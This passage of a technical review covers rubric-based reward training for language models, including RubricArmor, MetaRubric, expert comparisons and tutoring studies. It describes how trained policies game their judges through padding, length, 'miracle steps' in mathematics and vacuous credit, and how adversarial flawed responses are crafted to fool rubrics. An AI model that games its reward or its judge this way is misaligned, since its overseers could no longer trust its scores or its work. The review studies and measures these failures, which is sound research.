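- The square root measures how strongly the log-probability of a response depends on the policy's parameters.

Halving the total weight of the missing criteria halves the limit on the error, although the actual error may be far below it. The result also assumes that the criteria already in the rubric are right, which an automatic method can't guarantee.

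In one of Rezaei and colleagues' own examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric requires only that the response mention limewater turning milky. One response adds an unnecessary detail about solubility. Another adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is false because sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky. Rezaei and colleagues treat this claim as a useful point that the rubric fails to reward, but a criterion based on it would reward an error. The instructions to o3-mini make such mistakes more likely, because they require every new criterion to come from one of the responses.

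The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show why adjusting for length matters. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, with and without a correction for length. Arena-Hard is a similar test, but the Arena-Hard scores here are not corrected for length.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
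| Rubrics written by people | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| The same, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| The same, plus criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| The same, plus comparison with the initial model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| The same, plus comparison with the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Training on the human-written rubrics raised the ordinary win rate by 16.4 points but didn't improve the length-adjusted rate. Adding criteria during training raised the adjusted rate by 2.4 to 3.5 points over those rubrics. This is a real advantage if it holds up, though much smaller than the unadjusted gain of 8 or 9 points.

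The fixed general criteria came from the checklist study. One of them required the model to answer directly and without excess. Adding the criteria lowered the ordinary win rate by 2 points and raised the length-adjusted win rate by 2.3, as expected from a criterion against padding. That requirement alone produced much of the length-adjusted gain with far less work.

Comparing with the initial model gave an adjusted result 1.1 points better than comparing with the previous step. This could be because a habit that developed gradually would appear in two consecutive policies but not in the initial model. The difference is small enough that it could also be chance.

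With fixed pairs, a developer could compare responses from the pool in the same way before scoring them. This would find criteria missing from the rubric that distinguish those responses, but it couldn't reveal habits the policy develops later.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Zhang and colleagues argue that mistakes in ranking the best responses matter most. They start from a standard training objective, in which the policy seeks a high reward $r$ but pays a penalty for departing from the reference model. The ideal solution is

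$$p(y\mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The exponential gives high-scoring responses far more weight than low-scoring ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, it favors a response that scores 1 over one that scores 0.5 by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. If the reference model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top-scoring tenth of its responses makes up about 63% of what the trained policy writes. Scoring mistakes near the top of the ranking therefore affect the output much more than mistakes near the bottom. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a pool has the same weakness.

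How much harm this does depends on which responses the reward ranks highest. In one of their theoretical cases, the reward ranks the best 10% of responses in reverse. Even extremely strong optimization for that reward would leave the policy writing responses at the 90th percentile of true quality, which is still good. The result would be much worse if the highest score went to a poor response, such as the padded explanation.

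One method uses strong models to write a pool of responses, scores them with the current rubric, and has GPT-4.1 refine the rubric to distinguish the top two. It then repeats the process. In one medical example, two good answers tied until a new criterion required the answer to call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

On pairs of responses from a fairly strong model, the initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, with ties counted as wrong. After four rounds of refinement with strong responses, agreement rose to 49.2%, or to 47.9% when those responses came from a more varied set of models. On pairs of weaker responses, the same two refinements raised agreement from 66.2% to 68.9% and 69.8%, respectively. So even the refined rubrics often failed to separate two strong answers.

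Training Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO gave these results. The win rates are against Qwen3-8B.

| Rubric | Health win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | PRBench-Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| Refined with one pair of good responses | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
| Refined with one pair of great responses | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
| Refined with four varied pairs of great responses | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

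GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the responses for the win rates. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both so that a mismatch between two models' preferences wouldn't affect the comparison, but this means the win rates aren't an independent test. The two benchmarks are better evidence because experts wrote their rubrics. They could still reward a policy for including more, since presence criteria carry three-quarters of HealthBench's weight. In longer training runs, the varied refinements delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

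The method also does little to correct the imbalance between criteria that reward including something and criteria that penalize mistakes. The new imaging criterion, for example, is of the first kind. Only 6.6% of the refinements in the health data introduced penalties or prohibitions, and these came slightly more often from comparing good responses than from comparing great ones. Strong answers contain fewer obvious mistakes, so comparing them gives the model less material for criteria that penalize mistakes. A developer who wants such criteria as well should probably include some flawed answers in the comparison.

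### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, deliberately write flawed answers that the rubric fails to catch. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats two steps:

1. **Attack:** A model writes a response that should meet every criterion but contains a serious defect. The attack succeeds if the judge gives the response full marks and a second judge confirms that the defect is present and makes the response substantially worse.
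2. **Repair:** Another model revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision if the flawed response now fails at least one criterion, and a reviewer confirms that the rubric detects the defect without damaging the other valid criteria.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

The five-criterion rubric at the start of the fractions example would be easy to game. Someone could add to explanation A both the check from explanation B and the false statement "Halves are smaller than thirds because 2 is less than 3." The result would earn 10 points out of 10, one more than A, because the rubric has no criterion against false statements. Adding such a criterion might fix this, as might requiring the explanation to compare halves and thirds correctly.

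Yang and colleagues measured how often the rubrics selected the preferred response in existing pairs, counting ties as half. Averaged over nine sets of pairs, accuracy was 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt, 74.0% for Zhang and colleagues' method, and 77.1% for RubricArmor. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote a response that met the rubric but had no deliberate defect. Both the written response and the deliberate defect therefore seem necessary. The rubrics hardly grew (from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark), so the improvement came mostly from better criteria.

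They then trained three policies with GRPO. The table shows how many percentage points each policy gained in AlpacaEval win rate over the untrained model, with the length-adjusted gain after the slash.

| Policy | Rubric written directly | Zhang and colleagues' method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3.3 / 2.6 | 7.1 / 7.2 | 8.7 / 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5.2 / 1.3 | 12.3 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 4.7 |
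| Qwen3-4B | 3.1 / 1.8 | 3.9 / 2.0 | 5.1 / 2.5 |

After adjusting for length, RubricArmor had the best result for all three policies, but it led Zhang and colleagues' method by only 0.5 to 1.8 points. The adjustment removed more than half of the 7B policy's gain under every method. The 3B policy kept nearly all of its gain from both refined rubrics, so longer answers don't explain all of the improvement.

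The main weakness is that models both propose and confirm the defects. The rubric won't improve in ways that the attacker doesn't propose, and a mistake by the quality judge can introduce a bad criterion. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the second problem. The results are also only indirect evidence about gaming, because they measure preference, not whether the policies made fewer false statements.

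RubricArmor suits fixed pairs because it finishes before scoring begins. The successful attacks could also serve as hard negatives, since the old rubric would have labelled them as chosen. The experiments covered only online training, so we don't yet know whether this would improve DPO.

### Scoring the explanation as a whole

A developer can also leave the list incomplete and adjust the total for faults in the whole response. *MetaRubric* does this as part of a larger method:

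$$R = \min(s,\, U) \times \frac{1 + Q}{2}$$

- $s$ is the weighted rubric score, from 0 to 1.
- $U$ is the judge's estimate of how well the evidence supports the response's claims as a whole.
- $Q$ is the lowest of three marks, for relevance, coherence and concision.

Suppose the padded explanation scores 0.8 on the rubric but only 0.5 for support, and its lowest quality mark is 0.4, for concision. Its final score is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If the short one scores 0.6 on the rubric, with full support and a lowest quality mark of 0.8, its final score is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so it wins. This method is gentler than the correctness multiplier, since poor quality can at most halve the score and one small error need not reduce it to zero. However, the method depends on the judge noticing the faults.

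*MetaRubric* also addresses vacuous credit, where the judge credits something that isn't there. In one test, GPT-5.5 deleted everything relevant to a criterion from 1,000 responses that had earned credit for it. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit 82.0% of the time and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. The method therefore gives each criterion three scores, for whether the response satisfies it, contains the required content and supports it, and uses the lowest. Between stages of training, it rewrites unclear criteria and gives more weight to the kinds that the policy often fails.

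The method improved on ordinary GRPO, but the source of the improvement is unclear. On the accuracy part of HealthBench's harder questions, Qwen3-4B scored 8.83 before training, 10.56 after ordinary GRPO and 13.02 after the full method. Dr. GRPO, a variant that changes the training algorithm but not the rubric, reached 13.28. For Qwen3-8B, the full method scored slightly higher than Dr. GRPO, 10.34 to 9.72.

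The ablation tests are even less encouraging for the whole-response adjustment. When the rubric's wording and weights stayed fixed but the support and quality adjustments remained, the 4B model's score fell by 3.17 points to 9.85, below the result for ordinary GRPO. Every version kept the quality adjustment, so its separate effect is unknown. On this evidence, the gain depended on updating the rubric during training, though the study trained each configuration only once.

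A developer can't get the same benefit just by reusing the updated rubric. A fresh copy of the 4B model trained on the final rubric alone scored only 9.04. The criteria and weights had adapted to the mistakes the first policy was making late in training, and may not have suited a model at the beginning. A similar problem would arise with fixed pairs if a developer labelled them with a rubric adapted to a different policy. Comparing or attacking responses from the policy's own pool should give a more suitable rubric, and a developer who collects new pairs as the policy changes could repeat the process each time.

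## Testing for gains on measures the rubric does not define

Training on a rubric usually raises the rubric score, so a higher score is weak evidence of better explanations. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the trained policy scored higher on its rubrics, but blind judges preferred the untrained model. To tell whether explanations have improved, a developer needs measures that they did not use to write the rubric, label the pairs or decide when to stop training.

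### Five tests

The developer sets aside a few hundred questions and collects three explanations for each. One comes from the trained policy, one from the model it started as, and one from a control model trained the same way, but on pairs that the same judge labelled without the rubric. If the policy beats the starting model but not the control, the rubric probably wasn't responsible for the gain.

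| Test | False explanation it rules out | What could still explain the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Judges from other developers compare explanations without seeing the rubric | The policy learned to exploit mistakes peculiar to the training judge | A preference that most models share, such as for longer answers |
| A judge scores criteria that played no part in training | The policy learned only the criteria behind its labels | A habit of including more, which helps on any list of things to include |
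| The policy answers questions that have an answer key | A judge mistook fluent text for correct text | Right answers from bad reasoning, or more knowledge without better explaining |
| Judges compare explanations of similar length | Longer explanations won because of their length | Other confounders, such as tone or headings |
| Experts compare explanations without knowing which model wrote them | Model judges like things that people don't | Experts can follow an explanation that a learner can't |

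Blind judges should see each pair twice, with the order swapped, because some judges favor whichever text comes first. Their instructions also affect the verdict, as in the medical experiment, where the judges were told to watch for false claims.

Held-out criteria are useful only if they measure something that the training criteria don't. For the fractions question, "Uses no term that the student hasn't met" would be a good choice. It is an absence criterion, so a policy that has only learned to include more would not score higher on it.

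When solutions are graded only against an answer key, fluent prose doesn't affect the score, but neither does bad reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a solution that reaches the correct answer, 1/4, by the invalid step of cancelling the 6s in 16/64.

For the length test, suppose the trained policy wins 120 of 200 comparisons, or 60%. It wins 40 of the 80 in which the two explanations are about equally long, and 80 of the 120 in which its own is longer. Its whole advantage comes from the comparisons in which it wrote more. This doesn't prove that the judges were rewarding length, since the extra words may have supplied a missing step. The developer could check by giving both models the same word limit and repeating the comparison. The check would need more than 80 comparisons to be conclusive,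 because the margin of error on 80 is about 11 percentage points.

### Science questions with an answer key

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether training with rubrics carries over to questions with a single correct answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 science prompts, for which o3-mini had written rubrics based on reference answers. In the most successful version, GPT-4o-mini read each response with its rubric and gave one overall score from 1 to 10. They trained a control policy the same way, except that GPT-4o-mini scored its responses without a rubric.

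On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the policy trained with rubrics beat the control by up to a relative 7%. Each question has one correct option, so a judge's preferences can't explain the gain. But the gain is small. If the control answered 35% correctly, a 7% relative gain would bring the score to about 37.5%, or roughly five more of the benchmark's 198 questions. Gunjal and colleagues ran the test ten times with the options in different orders, but this doesn't show how much the result would vary if they retrained the policy. They had also chosen training prompts to match the benchmark's subjects.

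Some of the improvement may come from the reference answers. A policy trained with GPT-4o-mini comparing each response with a reference answer, without a rubric, did almost as well as the one trained with rubrics. In a separate experiment that breaks down the gains more clearly, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
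|---|---|
| The response alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

The best rubrics brought a gain of 12 points over scoring the response alone, and a reference answer brought about two-thirds of that. Rubrics also helped without a reference, so they don't just pass on its contents. However, HealthBench also scores responses with rubrics, and most of the weight is on presence criteria. Removing the criteria for common faults from the training rubrics did not change the score (37.2% either way). Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the model had written those criteria badly, but a test that mainly rewards inclusion may also be poor at detecting the harm from removing those criteria.

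They also tried four general criteria for every prompt, covering accuracy, completeness, concision and practical usefulness. This did worse than prompt-specific rubrics, so a developer with one general rubric for all explanations shouldn't assume these gains would carry over.

GPQA shows only whether the policy picks the right option. To learn anything about explanations, someone has to check the reasoning.

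### Sound solutions as well as right answers

Mang and colleagues checked both the answers and the reasoning. In one of their problems, a point goes through the same process six times: reflect it in the x-axis, move it up 2 units, then reflect it in the y-axis. The point ends at (−7, −1), and the question is where it began. A model trained only on final answers counted each step as a complete run, so it undid two runs instead of six. It still gave the correct answer, (−7, −1), because two runs return any point to where it started.

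They first sorted such cases into six kinds of flaw, including the miracle step, a sudden jump to the right result from steps that don't lead there. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote a 10-point rubric aimed at these flaws for each training problem and scored sample solutions. They trained a small model to predict the scores and used it as the judge for online reinforcement learning. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on about 9,000 problems. They trained a control policy the same way, except that its reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

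Gemini verified each full solution using the problem and the correct answer, without seeing the rubric. It looked for errors, logical gaps and imprecise steps, and ignored mistakes corrected later in the solution. It was given descriptions of the six flaws and told to report any others. A solution passed only if the final answer was right and Gemini found nothing wrong with the reasoning.

The table gives the results on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems. Pass@1024 counts a problem as solved if at least one of a policy's 1,024 attempts succeeds. The first row follows from the gaps Mang and colleagues report between the two measures.

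| What counts as success | Trained on final answers | Trained with rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Correct answer, and Gemini finds no flaw | 26.7% | 62.6% |

The policy trained with rubrics also did better on three other mathematics benchmarks. Across the evaluation, miracle steps fell 71%, from 175 to 50. Cases of ignoring a necessary condition, such as dividing by a quantity that might be zero, fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the final answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to more detailed working.

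The gain in sound reasoning, unlike the gain in final answers, depends on Gemini's verdicts. Gemini had also written the rubrics and scored the examples that the training judge learned from, and its verification instructions listed the same flaws that the rubrics targeted. Mang and colleagues therefore compared its verdicts with those of human experts. Gemini achieved an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and showed no bias towards the policy trained with rubrics. This makes a shared blind spot less likely to explain the result.

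Pass@1024 is very sensitive to the errors that remain. Suppose a policy reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning in 100 of its attempts at a problem, and Gemini wrongly passes 5% of flawed solutions. If those errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

and the problem counts as solved. In practice Gemini seems to have been stricter than this. On about 31% of the problems, the control found the right answer at least once and Gemini passed none of those solutions. Wrong passes would also help both policies, so they don't easily explain the difference. But a reader normally sees one solution, not the best of 1,024, and the gain in a single attempt could be much smaller.

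The solutions also grew longer during training. Mang and colleagues argue that the policy wasn't gaming length, because longer solutions were less likely to pass (a correlation of −0.24). But problem difficulty alone could produce that correlation, since harder problems need longer solutions and are easier to get wrong. Comparing similarly long solutions to the same problem would be a better check.

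The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from using rubrics. The control learned only from right and wrong answers, while the other policy learned indirectly from Gemini's judgement of whole solutions. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the rubrics from that of Gemini's judgement. A control that learned from Gemini's scores without rubrics would have helped separate them, but they considered it too expensive.

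It is also unclear whether the better working produced the answers. When Mang and colleagues made the control model answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems where it had used a miracle step, compared with 63% for other flawed solutions. They suspect that it had memorized some of the answers. A policy could learn to write a complete derivation for an answer that it still recalls. The derivation would be sound and might teach a student well, but it wouldn't show how the model got its answer.

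A developer could apply the same idea to fixed pairs by choosing two solutions with the same correct answer, one sound and one with a miracle step, so that the answer could not explain the preference. The rubric judge would make some mistakes, since 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were flawed.

### What experts preferred

The best evidence from human readers concerns research plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a language model extract research goals from published papers and, for each goal, ten criteria that a plan should meet. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. A criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan also satisfied seven general guidelines, including specificity, sound justification and efficient use of effort. They penalized plans of more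 than 750 words because early versions had grown much longer.

The researchers then recruited 25 machine learning experts and had three of them compare two plans for each of 100 goals. One plan came from the trained model and the other from the model before training, and they were labeled only A and B. The experts were allowed 45 minutes for each comparison, for a total of 225 hours. They saw the rubric only after recording their preferences and were told not to go back and change anything.

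| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan would be more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which proposes a sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do, how and why? | 43.7% |
| Which has less unnecessary work and complexity? | 36.4% |

The overall preference is unlikely to be due to chance. Goel and colleagues give a margin of error of 5.3 points, which is about right for 300 independent judgements. The judgements aren't fully independent, because three experts judged the same plans, but even 100 independent judgements would give a margin of about 9 points. When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model 31 times and the original model twice.

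The fifth row matters most for explanations, and the trained model did slightly worse on it. It did more clearly worse on the sixth. Experts found the new plans more thorough but more complicated, much as the medical answers became more complete but less concise. Efficiency was among the seven guidelines, so the cause can't simply be a missing criterion. During training, the training judge's efficiency scores rose while those from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger judge not used in training, fell.

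The word limit makes length a less likely explanation for the overall result, though one plan could still have been much longer than the other. The experts' questions overlapped with the training guidelines, so the test wasn't completely independent of what the policy had learned to do. The experts also predicted how useful a plan would be to an average graduate student rather than watching a student use it.

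Human ratings can correct for the biases of model judges only if people do the rating. Goel and colleagues caught one annotator using a language model during a pilot. For the main study, they hid white text in the instructions to make model use detectable, for example by causing a model to insert an odd phrase into its answer.

They trained a separate version of the model for each field. They also had three models compare plans on much larger sets of goals. The table shows how often each of these judges preferred the trained model's plans.

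| Field | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 62.2% | 80.0% | 51.8% |
| Medicine | 60.7% | 69.1% | 28.5% |
| Recent preprints in eight subjects | 55.9% | 64.8% | 29.3% |

A developer who used only Claude as a judge would conclude that training had made the medical plans worse, while one who used only Gemini would conclude that it had improved them. Claude's verdict also depended on whether it had the rubric. With the rubric, it judged that the medical plans met more of the criteria after training (43.5%, up from 38.8%). On the machine learning goals that experts had judged, GPT-5 agreed with the majority of experts 75% of the time, Gemini 74% and Claude 50%. This is a reason to trust Claude less on machine learning plans, but no experts judged the medical plans, so the disagreement about those remains unresolved.

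Some evidence also comes from criteria not used in training. The version trained on medical papers scored about 15% higher, in relative terms, than the original model on rubrics for machine learning goals. It must therefore have learned something more general than the contents of medical rubrics, perhaps better planning or the seven guidelines, which applied in every field.

Goel and colleagues used Claude's rubric scores to decide when to stop training. The training judge's scores kept rising, but after about 120 steps Claude's scores no longer kept up, and the later plans contained more unnecessary detail. The experts therefore tested the model from step 100, before the worst of the gaming. Stopping early is good practice, but it may make rubric training look safer than it would be without such a check.

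### When a plain prompt does as well

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) found much smaller benefits from rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment experiments. In each case, a copy of the model being trained judged the outputs. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5, stood in for a human expert and gave detailed written feedback with a score out of 100.

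They measured each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{s_{\text{method}} - s_{\text{start}}}{s_{\text{expert}} - s_{\text{start}}}$$

- $s_{\text{method}}$ is the expert's average score for the policy after training with the method.
- $s_{\text{start}}$ is the score before training.
- $s_{\text{expert}}$ is the score after training directly on the expert's own scores, which would take far too much of a real expert's time.

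Training on the expert's scores improved the stories by 39 points and the plans by 18. To get close to this with less feedback, Ye and Benton had a strong model write rubrics from ten responses at a time and the expert's and weak judge's assessments of them. They generated 10 or 20 rubrics this way, kept the three that brought the weak judge closest to the expert, and trained on the average score from those three. When the expert's scores began to fall, they stopped training and generated new rubrics.

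| Judge's instructions | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Plans, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grading prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics | up to 35% | about 35% |

For the stories, rubrics raised the expert's score by about 14 points, and the plain prompt raised it by about 3. For the plans, rubrics raised it by about 6 points and the plain prompt by about 7. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so the one-point difference means little, but it gives no sign that rubrics helped Haiku.

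With the plain prompt, the expert's scores began to fall within a few hundred steps even though the judge's scores kept rising. The 8% and 39% are the best results from before the expert's scores fell, and finding them took regular checks by the expert. Rewriting the rubrics helped little after the first round. Ye and Benton interpret this to mean that once a policy has adapted to a judge, new instructions alone can't easily correct the judge.

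Changing the judge itself worked much better. Fine-tuning it on the expert's full written assessments let the policies recover 80% to 100% of the gap. A judge trained only on the expert's scores was much easier to exploit, and the expert's ratings began to fall within 200 steps of every update. The reasons for a score seem to contain information missing from the score itself, just as the marks behind a preference label contain more than the label.

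These results may be consistent with those of Gunjal and colleagues, who found that rubrics helped when the judge was GPT-4o-mini. Rubrics may be most useful to a weak judge, because a stronger one already recognises much of what they describe. Ye and Benton suggest something similar, although comparing two models on two different tasks can't establish it. If this explanation is right, developers who use today's much stronger judges may gain less from adding a rubric than the older studies imply.

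This test has limits too. The expert was a model from the same developer as Haiku, and the rubrics had to reproduce that expert's preferences from a few examples. A rubric that human experts wrote for explanations might contain knowledge the judge lacks. Explaining is also less like writing a story than like solving a mathematics problem.

### Fixed pairs, tested without the rubric

All of these experiments used online training. Chen and colleagues used fixed pairs instead. Their method, RubricOpt, adds a rubric to the prompt during DPO. After training, the models answered benchmark questions without the rubric, so they could not simply follow its instructions. The next table compares them with models trained with ordinary DPO on the same pairs. BBH is a collection of reasoning tasks, MATH-Hard contains difficult mathematics problems, and the average also includes five other benchmarks with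 checkable answers.

| Model | Training | BBH | MATH-Hard | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 12.8 | 62.2 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary DPO | 15.4 | 39.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | DPO with rubric | 19.6 | 43.4 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 37.4 | 70.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary DPO | 38.7 | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | DPO with rubric | 48.3 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
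| Mistral-7B | None | 37.0 | 19.7 | 46.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary DPO | 40.4 | 20.9 | 45.3 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO with rubric | 32.5 | 21.5 | 45.3 |

For Qwen3-4B, adding the rubric recovered about half of what ordinary DPO had lost, but the model's average score was still lower than before training. Qwen3-8B gained almost 10 points on BBH over ordinary DPO, while Mistral lost 8. Some of the changes in BBH scores may not reflect reasoning. Many BBH tasks offer only a few options, so Qwen3-4B's score of 12.8 suggests that it often failed to give its answer in the expected form.

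The choice of preference data also mattered. With a different set of pairs, the rubric raised Qwen3-4B's average by only 0.18 points over ordinary DPO. On three tests in which a judge scored open-ended answers, the rubric improved all three models' scores by 2.6% to 4.5% on average, but the judge's preferences could account for some of that gain.

Chen and colleagues also had the trained Qwen3-4B revise the rubric in response to its failures, and it changed one clause to say more precisely when a factual claim needs support. They then continued training one copy of the model with the old rubric and another with the new one. On one open-ended test, the copy trained with the new rubric scored 6.83 out of 10, compared with 6.42 for the other copy, but both scored below the 6.93 from before the extra training. Scores on BBH and another open-ended test hardly changed. The feedback behind the revision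 came partly from questions used in the final test, which should have favored the new rubric.

Because the rubric didn't choose any of the labels, these results can't show whether pairs labelled with a rubric produce better explanations.

### Which results count for most

The ranking below lists the strongest evidence about explanations first. It gives more weight to human readers and checks of reasoning than to answer keys, because answer keys are harder to game but don't measure how good an explanation is.

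| Study | What decided the result | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Experts who had not yet seen the rubric | Better plans overall, but no clearer and more complicated |
| Mang and colleagues | An answer key, and a model whose verdicts largely matched people's | More right answers and sounder reasoning |
| Gunjal and colleagues | An answer key | A small gain in right answers |
| Ye and Benton | A stronger model in place of an expert | A gain for one model and none for the other |
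| Chen and colleagues | Mostly answer keys | Gains for some models and losses for others |

The first two results make it hard to argue that rubric training only teaches a policy to game its judge. Neither shows that it makes explanations clearer, and the expert study weakly suggests that it makes them less clear. As evidence, the blind judgments in the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues would rank just below the mathematics study. The judges came from three developers, but no one checked their overall preferences against people's.

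RubricOpt ranks last because it never used its rubric to label pairs, even though its answer keys are as strict as any. Fixed pairs therefore have the weakest support. CAPS raised scores on instruction-following tests that a program can mark, but those tests don't require the model to explain anything. A blind expert comparison of two DPO policies, one trained on labels a judge gave with a rubric and the other on labels the same judge gave without one, would be much more informative.

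## Whether students and readers understand more

Experts can prefer an explanation that doesn't help learners understand, so the way to find out whether an explanation works is to test the people who read it. Most of the research that comes close to this is about tutoring, where a language model helps a student work through a problem over several turns. A tutor's turn may be a single question, so the results apply only loosely to written explanations.

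*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) placed 88 studies of LLM tutors on an evidence ladder by the strongest claim about learners that each study could support.

| Level | Kind of evidence | Studies that stop at this level |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | A component or a single response works as intended | 12 |
| E2 | The teaching is of good quality, according to people or models | 49 |
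| E3 | A learner's next action or the result of a task | 17 |
| E4 | Measured learning by real people | 9 |
| E5 | Learning that lasts or transfers to new material | 1 |

The levels don't describe how well researchers ran a study or whether the result was positive. A trial that finds no learning still counts as E4. A rubric score for teaching is E2 evidence at best, however good the criteria are.

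### Adding a prediction of the student's next answer

The 2025 dialogue study by Scarlatos and colleagues, the source of the human tutors' rubric scores cited earlier, used fixed preference pairs and tried to go beyond the rubric. Adak and colleagues place it at E3.

For each point in a tutoring dialogue, Scarlatos and colleagues collected four possible tutor turns. One came from the human tutor and one from GPT-4o, which had the teaching criteria in its prompt. The other two came from small Llama models with a generic instruction to act as a mathematics tutor. GPT-4o marked each turn on six criteria and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. A separate model, LLMKT, estimated the probability that the student would answer the tutor's next question correctly. The final score combined the two:

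$$s = \lambda\, y + (1-\lambda)\, r$$

- $y$ is the predicted probability of a correct answer.
- $r$ is the overall rubric score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- $\lambda$ is the weight on the prediction, normally 0.5.

Two turns became a pair if their scores differed by more than 0.1, which produced 9,662 pairs. Two turns with the same rubric score therefore formed a pair only if their predicted probabilities differed by more than 0.2.

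Scarlatos and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on GPT-4o's turns and then trained it with DPO. They also fine-tuned a separate copy on the human tutors' turns.

| Tutor | Predicted correct answers | Rubric score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama, prompted with the criteria | 0.43 | 7.20 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on human turns | 0.47 | 4.73 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on GPT-4o's turns | 0.47 | 8.93 |
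| The same, after DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 |

DPO raised predicted correctness well above GPT-4o's and brought the rubric score almost level with GPT-4o's. The two fine-tuned versions had the same predicted correctness, although one scored almost twice as high on the rubric. According to this predictor, then, a tutor can meet many more of the criteria without making a correct reply more likely.

Scarlatos and colleagues also trained versions with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and tested them on 500 turns. Increasing $\lambda$, which gives the prediction more weight, generally raised predicted correctness and lowered the rubric score, except at the ends of the range. Going from 0.75 to 1 did not raise predicted correctness further, and going from 0.25 to 0 lowered the rubric score, even though at 0 the labels depended on the rubric alone. Scarlatos and colleagues suggest that a little of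 each signal helps with the other, but differences this small could also be noise.

### Easier questions

In one dialogue, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen. The student mistakes her revenue of $60 a dozen for profit. GPT-4o responds that she makes $5 on each half dozen and tells the student to recalculate the total. LLMKT predicts a 0.59 chance that the student will then reply correctly. The DPO policy instead asks the student to divide $50 by 2, which raises the predicted chance to 0.84. Both tutor responses score 10 out of 10 on the rubric.

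Scarlatos and colleagues found that the policy raised the prediction mainly by setting concrete, more manageable tasks. A smaller step may be what a confused student needs, but a student can halve 50 without understanding why takings aren't profit.

In a simple model of test answers, a student with ability $a$ answers a question of difficulty $d$ correctly with probability $\sigma(a-d)$. Making the question easier therefore raises this probability just as increasing the student's ability does. An increase from 0.49 to 0.65 requires $a-d$ to rise by about 0.66, and easier questions could produce all of that rise without any learning.

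The rubric was meant to discourage oversimplified turns, and many of the policy's questions do require some thought, such as how long it takes to download 200 GB at 2 GB a minute. But the predicted score can't show how much of the gain came from better teaching. Measuring that would require giving every student the same question afterwards.

No real students took part, and LLMKT both helped to label the pairs and measured the result. Given one turn that led to a correct reply and one that didn't, LLMKT ranks them correctly about 76% of the time. That figure comes from existing dialogues, not from turns that a policy learned to write to raise LLMKT's predictions. As with a rubric judge, some of the gain could come from LLMKT's mistakes.

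Scarlatos and colleagues also asked two university students to assess 50 tutor turns from ten dialogues. The annotators ranked three versions of each turn by how likely the student in the dialogue was to reply correctly, and scored each version on the rubric, without knowing which tutor had written it.

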